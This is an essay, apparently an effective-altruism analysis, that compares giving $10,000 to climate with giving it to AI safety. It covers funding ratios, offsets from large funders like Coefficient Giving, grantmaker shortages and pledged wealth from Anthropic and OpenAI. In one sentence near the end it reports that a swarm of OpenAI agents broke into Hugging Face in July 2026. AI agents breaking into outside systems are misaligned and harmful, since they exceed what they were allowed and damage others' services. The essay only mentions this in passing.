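Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Robust to Risk* that society spends about 200 times as much on climate as philanthropists do. At that ratio, if philanthropists made the rest of the spending 1% more effective, the gain would be worth twice what they gave. The researchers conclude that almost all high-impact climate philanthropy works through politics in the broadest sense.

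Amira's guess relies on something similar. She thought that doubling climate giving, at a cost of $12 billion, would solve 5% of climate change. Even if doubling all climate finance solved the entire problem, each $100 billion would solve only 5% of it. Her guess therefore implies that a donated dollar does at least eight times as much as an ordinary climate dollar. That would be hard to believe if donations bought solar panels, but it is more plausible if they change what governments buy.

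Founders Pledge has tried to steer public money this way. Just after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, it granted $850,000 to the Clean Air Task Force and $400,000 to Carbon180, which promotes carbon removal (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, 2021, *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*). Carbon180 had recommended much more federal money for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and the 2021 infrastructure law provided $3.5 billion for machines that do this.

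The $400,000 grant would, on average, have moved more public money than it cost if it raised the chance of getting the $3.5 billion by more than 1 in 8,750. That threshold is so low that this kind of grant looks attractive, but nobody could detect such a small change in the odds, so a donor could believe the grant had worked without ever finding out whether it did. The public money might also have done good elsewhere. Ackva and colleagues believed the grants had been quite successful, and thought it plausible that the two groups had significantly influenced the parts of the infrastructure law they worked on. But Ackva and colleagues work for the organisation that made the grants and had not yet done a detailed analysis.

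Another case is the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which the US Energy Department set up to fund early full-scale projects. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can impact $60B of innovation funding* credits the office's creation directly to research that donors paid for, including a 2019 report from the EFI Foundation, an energy policy group. That report built on several earlier proposals, so its funders can claim only part of the credit. Still, an outside proposal to reorganise a government department is a good example of work that a donor can fund and the department is unlikely to commission.

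Opportunities like these can fill up quickly. While examining further grants after Biden's victory, Ackva and colleagues came to think that advocacy for quick wins in Washington was increasingly saturated, and that the groups doing the most important work already had enough money. Public budgets were growing fast at the time, but another donation to this work would have achieved less than earlier ones.

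The return also depends on who governs. Founders Pledge's *The implications of Biden's victory for impact-focused climate philanthropy* estimated that Biden's win made climate advocacy roughly ten times as effective as it would have been under a second Trump term. When that second term came, Ackva and colleagues reduced their estimates for American projects. They applied a 43% discount for the risk that Congress would fail to pass new policies, and a 30% discount for the risk that staff cuts would leave parts of the Energy Department unable to operate. If the two risks were independent, a project exposed to both would keep about 40% of its estimated value.

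Donors can also push public policy in the wrong direction, and large public budgets can multiply the effect of that mistake just as they can multiply the value of a gift. Ackva and colleagues criticise large environmental groups for opposing deals that would have made it easier to build energy projects. The groups objected that the deals would also help some fossil fuel projects, although most of the benefit would have gone to clean energy. Ackva and colleagues think the climate might have been better off if these groups had had less power.

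### Poorly funded solutions to a well-funded problem

Total spending on a field can hide large differences within it. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that donors should ask how much money a particular solution receives, not just how much the problem does. For example, funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war but only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people after one.

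The post's climate example was less successful. It called rainforest protection one of the most effective climate solutions and said only a few organisations worked on it. A commenter replied that this was "very wrong empirically", because almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. ClimateWorks reports that forests were consistently among the three best-funded sectors of foundations' climate giving from 2019 to 2023, which supports the commenter. The post's general argument still holds, but a donor who has heard of only a few groups in an area can easily conclude, wrongly, that it is neglected.

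In 2021, Ackva and colleagues estimated that cleaner industry received only about 2% of philanthropic climate money. Menon and Dooley (2026) report in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* that over 70% of the foundation money meant for a single country or region in 2024 went to the United States and Europe. This may be reasonable, since technology that becomes cheap there can spread elsewhere, but it leaves much less for the places where energy use is growing fastest.

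In *Climate stabilization a draft ITN update* (2026), Segall and Margetts argue that governments should prepare to manage technologies that might slow the collapse of ice sheets or reflect some sunlight back into space. They estimate that governance and advocacy in this much smaller area get less than $15 million a year worldwide. AI safety philanthropy gets at least 40 times as much, so a donor who compared the two figures would conclude that AI safety was the more crowded field.

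That comparison would be unfair unless the donor also looked for a small, poorly funded area within AI safety. Segall and Margetts, who work for an advocacy group in their field, compare the $15 million with trillions of dollars of expected damage. But cutting emissions would prevent some of the same damage. A consistent estimate would either include the money spent on cutting emissions or count only the damage that better governance of these technologies could prevent.

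Funders may also have avoided the area deliberately. Segall and Margetts acknowledge that 80,000 Hours advises against careers in solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight). One worry is that temperatures would jump if people started it and then stopped suddenly. Segall and Margetts think this risk makes governance more important. That is a fair reply, but a donor should look into such objections before treating a lack of money as an opportunity.

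They also mention a private company that raised about $60 million to develop the technology, more than the $15–50 million the whole field usually receives in a year. The company doesn't help governments decide whether and how to use the technology, and its progress makes that work more urgent. A donor who simply added the company's money to the field's total would underestimate how neglected that work is.

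### What counts as AI safety spending?

AI raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. One commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* suggested that all of Alphabet's operating expenses, $203 billion in 2022, could count as AI safety spending, since the company presumably doesn't want to end the world and its programmers try to make code do what they intend. By that count, all climate finance would be only about ten times Alphabet's AI safety spending.

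Another commenter replied that only a few handfuls of people at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, worked on technical safety, and that the whole field spent a few hundred million dollars. This reply is more convincing, because most of Alphabet's spending would not replace a gift to an AI safety group, and some of it funds the systems that worry the donor.

Company safety research is different and should count. A company team that looks for ways to detect deception in AI models does much the same work as a donor-funded university group, and may have better access to the models. Grilo's correction added only $34 million for companies, but that was for 2023, and the companies are much larger now. If they now spend, for example, $1 billion a year on safety, and half of that replaces donations, the AI safety total rises from $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion. Climate philanthropy would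 then be about 11 times as large as AI safety funding, rather than 20 times.

*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* also warns against comparing a part of one field with a part of another when one represents its field better than the other does. A ratio based on philanthropy alone probably makes technical AI safety research look more neglected than it is, though it also leaves out some overlapping climate money.

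Some AI safety work depends on money that doesn't come from AI companies. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among Jaan Tallinn's priorities, and a company is unlikely to pay people to campaign for limits on its own products. The Astralis Foundation, another funder in the bulletin, refuses money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. Company safety budgets can replace very little of the funding for groups that need this independence, and as the companies grow, these groups have more corporate behaviour to try to influence.

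The donor should also sort government money by what it buys. The bulletin describes the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The fund's backers include philanthropic funders and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A donor who wants to fund similar research should count all of that money, whoever it came from. The salaries of officials who write AI rules are more like the steel and cement programme, because a donor can pay for outside research that helps the officials write better rules.

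The right total depends on the gift. A donor considering a technical research group should count similar work at companies, universities and government institutes. A donor considering a policy group should mainly count other funding for independent policy work, in both AI safety and climate. If they leave wind farms out of the climate total because donations don't pay for them, they should also leave out AI companies' spending on computing and products.

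## How do other funders and new AI wealth change the donor's answer?

So far, the comparison between giving $10,000 to climate and to AI safety has assumed that other funders don't react. That assumption is risky in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving supplies most of the grants and may give a group less if other donors give it more. New wealth from AI companies could also change the answer soon by adding far more money than the field has ever had.

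### When a large funder would have paid anyway

Suppose an AI safety group needs $1 million for next year, and a large funder has decided to cover whatever the group can't raise elsewhere. If the donor gives $10,000, the funder pays $990,000 instead of $1 million. The group has the same budget either way, so the gift doesn't fund any extra work there. It leaves the large funder with another $10,000, and the good the gift does depends on how the funder uses that money.

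The offset in this case is 100%. If the funder cut its grant by only $5,000, the offset would be 50%. The group would have $5,000 more than before, and the other $5,000 would go to the funder's next use. In general, each dollar of the gift is worth:

(1 − offset) × value at the group + offset × value in the next use

Amira, one of the two imaginary donors, thought that a dollar for a typical AI safety group did as much good as $12 for climate. The table shows what her $10,000 is worth in climate giving, depending on what the funder does next with its money. The funder might make another, slightly less good AI safety grant, worth $10 per dollar. It might support a cause that Amira considers no better than climate, worth $1 per dollar. Or it might never spend the money.

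| Offset | Another AI safety grant | A cause no better than climate | Never spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 50% | $110,000 | $65,000 | $60,000 |
| 90% | $102,000 | $21,000 | $12,000 |

If she gave to climate and nobody reacted, the gift would be worth $10,000. A gift to AI safety is worth more in every case, but only slightly more in the last one. People who assume that a 90% offset wastes 90% of a gift are using the last column, which is much too pessimistic if the funder has other good AI safety grants to make.

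*The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* (abrahamrowe, 2025) explains that the same reasoning applies to people who advise funders. An adviser who moves $1 million from a use worth 95 units of good per dollar to one worth 105 adds 10 million units. Moving $1 million from something useless to something worth 10 units per dollar adds the same amount. The gain depends on how much better the new use is than the old one, so an offset does little harm when a funder's next grant is nearly as good as its last. As abrahamrowe accepts, though, even very good projects may differ enormously in cost-effectiveness, and a large funder that runs out of them may spend its money on something much worse or not at all.

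A high offset could make AI safety the better choice for Ben than climate, even though he thought a dollar for AI safety did only as much good as 20 cents for climate. Suppose the large funder would spend any freed money on malaria nets, which Ben considers three times as good as climate work. With a 90% offset, his $10,000 gift to AI safety would do as much good as $27,200 for climate, almost all of it from the nets. But if he bought the nets himself, his gift would do as much good as $30,000 for climate. A donor who faces a high offset is mostly paying for the large funder's next grant, and should ask whether they would have chosen that grant themselves.

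Offset also makes it less important to pick the best charity from a list. Suppose an adviser recommends an excellent group and a fairly good one, and expects to raise enough for both. If the donor supports the excellent group, the adviser directs another donor to the fairly good one. Whichever the donor picks, both groups reach their targets and the extra $10,000 goes to the next group on the list. The choice matters more if the adviser can't easily find another donor, for example because a group needs the money this week.

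The large funder may also spend the freed money too late to help. Suppose it spends a tenth of its original assets each year, and Amira thinks AI safety work will help only if it is done within three years. The funder would spend only about 30% of the freed money in that time. The next AI safety grant would then be worth $3 per dollar instead of $10, and her gift at a 90% offset would be worth $39,000 instead of $102,000.

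Climate gifts can also be offset. When a donor leaves, others may fill part of the gap, as Founders Pledge did when Gates closed his policy programme. But a missing $10,000 will rarely prompt that, and no single funder dominates climate philanthropy as Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety. Offset therefore mainly complicates the AI safety side of the comparison. The donor can ask a group what its largest funder would do if the group received another $10,000, though the group has an incentive to say the funder would give just as much.

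### Money that a large funder can't replace

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed that it could typically recommend AI safety grants to other donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is Coefficient Giving's main partner.

Good Ventures chooses not to fund some groups that Coefficient Giving thinks are excellent, including some conservative AI policy groups. It would have given these groups nothing, so another donor's gift to them doesn't replace a Good Ventures grant. Policy groups also need funders whose politics suit them, which is why Coefficient Giving called money "less fungible in policy work".

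Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one funder, so an outside donation can lead Coefficient Giving to give more instead of less. Suppose a group will accept no more than half its budget from Coefficient Giving, which is willing to give more. If an outside donor gives $10,000, the group can accept another $10,000 from Coefficient Giving, and its budget rises by $20,000.

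The gift does less than twice as much good, because Coefficient Giving could have spent its $10,000 on something else. On Amira's figures, the extra $20,000 does $240,000 worth of good at the group, but Coefficient Giving's next grant would have done $100,000 worth, so her gift adds $140,000. It would add the full $240,000 only if Coefficient Giving had no other use for the money.

Coefficient Giving made the 2-to-5-times claim while recruiting donors and gave no calculation to support it. But the basic idea is plausible, because a funder that turns down some good grants for reasons other than their quality will leave good opportunities for others. Coefficient Giving also admitted that it had been slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, and that a smaller fund had supported some of this work in the meantime.

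JulianHazell (2026), who worked there as a grantmaker for two and a half years, gives some support for this in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. He wrote that funders' preferences sometimes stop grantmakers from supporting work they think is good. He hadn't found this a big problem himself, but knew others who had.

Even if the claim is right, it compares some AI safety grants with others, not with climate giving. If Good Ventures' marginal dollar is worth $10 of climate giving to Amira, a dollar to the better grants is worth $20 to $50, but she had already chosen AI safety. On the same assumptions, Good Ventures' marginal dollar is worth about 17 cents of climate giving to Ben, and a dollar to the better grants is worth 33 to 83 cents, so he should still give to climate.

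Our donor may not get access to these grants either, since Coefficient Giving offered personal advice to people giving at least $250,000 a year. Someone with $10,000 could use one of the pooled funds it mentioned, such as Longview Philanthropy's. A pooled fund may find the same good projects, but a policy group that wants to show it has conservative supporters gains less from a donation made in a fund's name.

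The advantage should also shrink as more outside donors arrive. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that in 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than her and Moskovitz. That was roughly a fifth of the total across all causes given in Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

### How much money can the field absorb?

A shortage of people who can assess grants already limits how quickly AI safety funders spend their money. In March 2026, JulianHazell roughly estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work full-time. He expected them to direct over $1 billion that year, or at least $17–33 million each. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw staff reject proposals that seemed good enough to fund, or leave them waiting too long, because there wasn't time to review them properly.

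In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says he expects a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in their first year. If Coefficient Giving doesn't make the hire, he thinks the money will usually sit in an account for another year.

How this shortage affects our donor depends on which group they support. If they choose a well-known group that a large funder has already approved, the offset may be high and the freed money may sit unused for a while. If they find a good group that large funders haven't had time to assess, there may be almost no offset. The second kind of gift is better in principle but harder to get right. 80,000 Hours warns that some groups lack money because funders turned them down for good reasons. A donor with a full-time job may not be able to tell which ones.

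Both accounts are meant to attract people to grantmaking, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so both sources have some reason to emphasise the shortage of staff. A lack of good projects may also be part of the problem. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed that having too few staff had held back its grantmaking, but said that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

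Grantmakers can create some of these projects by approaching possible founders or inviting proposals on a topic. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. This is an impressive result for a small grant, but it took years.

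Established groups can use large sums sooner. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, got $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Smith. But the number of groups like Redwood is limited. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. If several billion dollars a year arrived soon, the field would have to spend about as much in a year or two as it had in its whole history, and the last grants would probably be much less useful than the first.

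### Pledged, paid and meant for AI safety

The new money would come mainly from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and its rival OpenAI. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The table shows the main sums that people connected with the two companies have promised or set aside for good causes.

| Source | Approximate value | When charities might get it | Purpose |
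|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | no timetable | mostly undecided |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | mostly from spring 2027 | each employee chooses |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | undecided, and not legally binding | undecided |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130–200 billion | $1 billion pledged for 2026 | includes AI resilience and disease |

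The Anthropic figures come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The first two use the share price on 23 November, and the third uses the slightly lower price at which the company first sold its shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. The higher figure follows from Alexander Berger's estimate in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the new philanthropic assets total perhaps $400 billion, with roughly half linked to the foundation.

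Very little of this has reached charities. Anthropic has moved about 847 million shares, or 5% of the company, into its fund, but Anthropic owns the fund. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but these pledges are "voluntary, revocable" expressions of intent, according to the company's listing documents. The employees' gifts are closer to happening. The company matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

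Even less of it is clearly meant for AI safety. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company, and that the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political gifts. The one use it has suggested for the fund is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Its other recent commitments have a similar emphasis:

- $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market
- $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI
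- $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area
- $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards

Only the last of these is AI safety funding as defined here, and it makes up about 9% of the $440 million.

Employees and founders have their own charitable interests. In July, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reported a wave of donations to help chickens, pigs and other farmed animals. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the US Treasury Secretary said that at least one Anthropic founder will give to a government savings scheme for American children. But hundreds of people at the two companies are concerned about AI safety, and Berger expects giving to it to rise by historically large amounts. AI safety could therefore receive a much larger share of this money than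 it does of ordinary giving, but any figure is a guess.

Berger told Smith that the new wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American giving. That figure covers all causes and is less than 10% of what Americans already give. It is based on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two companies' listings would create about $370 billion of philanthropic assets, and on the assumption that donors will spend 10% of those assets each year.

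The political theorist Rob Reich, who debated Berger at the Asterisk event, thought that could be far too high. Wealthy people have typically given away only 1–1.5% a year, which would be about $4–6 billion on Ransohoff's figures. He also worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them wait as long as they like before passing the money to a charity. Berger replied that these accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich said that, despite this average, some people leave their money there for life.

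Reich also saw a case for a higher figure, since people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have good reason to give quickly. Berger agreed that the range of outcomes was very wide. If 5% of the new giving went to AI safety, the field would gain about $2 billion a year on Berger's forecast but only $0.2–0.3 billion at the rates Reich described.

### Would new money make the donor's gift less useful?

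More money for AI safety would weaken the argument from neglectedness. Coefficient Giving alone expects to give the field more than $1 billion in 2026, so suppose the total from all philanthropists is $1.5 billion. If climate philanthropy stays at $12 billion, it would be 8 times as large as AI safety philanthropy instead of 20 times. If Amira's other estimates stay the same, AI safety would be 4.8 times as good as climate, down from 12.

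If AI donors then added $2 billion a year, the gap would fall to about 3.4 to 1, and AI safety would be only about twice as good as climate. Amira should switch to climate once AI safety giving passes $7.2 billion a year. That would take $5.7 billion a year in new giving, or 14% of Berger's $40 billion. This could happen within a few years, so she should redo the comparison every year, including her estimate of tractability.

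But some AI safety groups need money that isn't tied to AI companies, and many of the new donors own shares in one. Strict AI laws could make those shares less valuable. Even if the donors never interfere with a group that campaigns for such laws, its opponents could accuse it of serving a company's interests.

Some critics think the problem already exists. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the effective altruism movement, which many AI safety donors belong to, has grown too close to AI companies. Coefficient Giving is also connected to the industry through Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that, according to a spokesperson, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it.

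Redwood shows why independence can matter. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse what had happened. People would have had more reason to doubt Redwood's findings if most of its budget had come from OpenAI's foundation.

Independent money might keep its value even as the field grows. If AI donors raised the field's total funding from $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion, a typical dollar would do about 43% as much good as before. An independent dollar would have to be 2.3 times as useful as a typical one to make up for this. That seems plausible for a watchdog or policy group that refuses money from AI companies and their staff, but unlikely for most technical research, because a method for detecting deception in AI models works equally well whoever paid for it.

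A climate donor who earns a living as a teacher or a plumber is the kind of supporter such a watchdog needs. A $10,000 gift can help in the same way as it would under Coefficient Giving's arrangement with its grantees, though it won't make a group independent by itself. If a group limits AI-linked money to a third of its budget, each dollar from an ordinary donor lets it accept another 50 cents of AI-linked money.

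### What if AI shares fall?

Much of the new giving depends on the share prices of one or two companies. Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion on the day the shares began trading. Canelakes calculates that they were worth about $144 billion four days later, because the share price had fallen from roughly $95 to under $88. The fund's design strengthens this link, since Anthropic may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half.

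Scrutiny of AI companies could therefore depend on how well those companies are doing. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The harm from a fall in valuations would depend on its cause. If investors decided that AI progress had stalled, AI safety groups would lose money when their work had become less urgent. If shares fell because of a serious AI accident, the same groups might have to dismiss staff when governments most needed their help.

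Effective altruist charities suddenly lost a major funder when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who heads one such charity, told Pollard that they have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having more donors may not be enough, because a group with 500 supporters who all hold Anthropic shares could lose most of its income at once.

A donor whose income doesn't depend on AI could help by promising a group steady support for several years, or by saving some money for a bad year. Berger, by contrast, thinks donors who have money now should spend it faster, because the best funding gaps may be gone once the new wealth arrives.

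For the next few months, his argument is probably the better guide. Most Anthropic employees can't give much before spring, and a group that needs $10,000 to hire someone in January can't wait for them. Someone who gives $10,000 every year can do some of both by giving this year's money now and continuing to give if AI shares fall.
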